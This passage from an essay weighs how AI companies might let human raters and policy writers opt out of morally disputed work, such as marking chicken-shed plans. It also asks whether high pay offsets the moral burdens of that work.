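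These are reasons to design opt-outs carefully, but they don't justify refusing them. The company can offer contractors the same terms as employees, ask for only a short explanation, and limit how much disputed work anyone does. It also needs enough staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that many studies link short staffing to burnout among people who work on responsible AI. Reassignment makes this worse if a colleague has to do two jobs. People who decline to apply a rule should still have a part in reviewing it.

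It is also unfair to say that everyone who takes over such work lacks scruples. A rater who grew up on a chicken farm may have thought about the birds as hard as the vegan has and reached a different conclusion. If that rater takes over the shed plans, and a colleague who thinks farmers need to hear about suffering takes over the engineer's long answers, nobody has to act against their convictions.

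People shouldn't gain by opting out, though. If refusing shed plans meant an easier day, some people would find reasons to object to them. Assigning similarly difficult work to those who refuse would remove that temptation.

### Whether good pay settles the matter

Many AI staff chose their jobs freely and earn a great deal, so perhaps their pay already compensates them for the burdens of the work. Griffin told Maastricht University that talk of unions feels almost frivolous in a profession with such good pay and conditions, and that "pretty much everyone has a price". One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees claimed to work "as a mercenary", selling time and leaving emotions out of it.

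For some staff this is largely right. Carlsmith knew a good deal about what he was joining, published his doubts and agreed on terms for his writing. If he finds the work distressing, he can hardly say he wasn't warned. But companies change their rules after people join. High salaries also don't seem to compensate people for moral burdens. If they did, a policy writer who thinks the sheds are cruel would earn more than a colleague in the same job who doesn't.

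Her salary also can't make up for what others lose. If it keeps her quiet or slowly changes her mind, the public loses an honest opinion and the chickens lose one of the few people arguing for them. Neither the public nor the chickens agreed to this, though she may have.

A well-paid policy writer can fairly bear some of the burden of objecting, such as a duller project for a month, but she shouldn't get a worse performance rating for it. The rater can bear much less, and the company could spare the rater this burden at almost no extra cost. Marking thirty shed plans at 15 minutes each takes seven and a half hours, or $112.50 at $15 an hour. The company would pay the rater the same to compare plans for tomato greenhouses instead, and it could pay someone else the same to mark the sheds.
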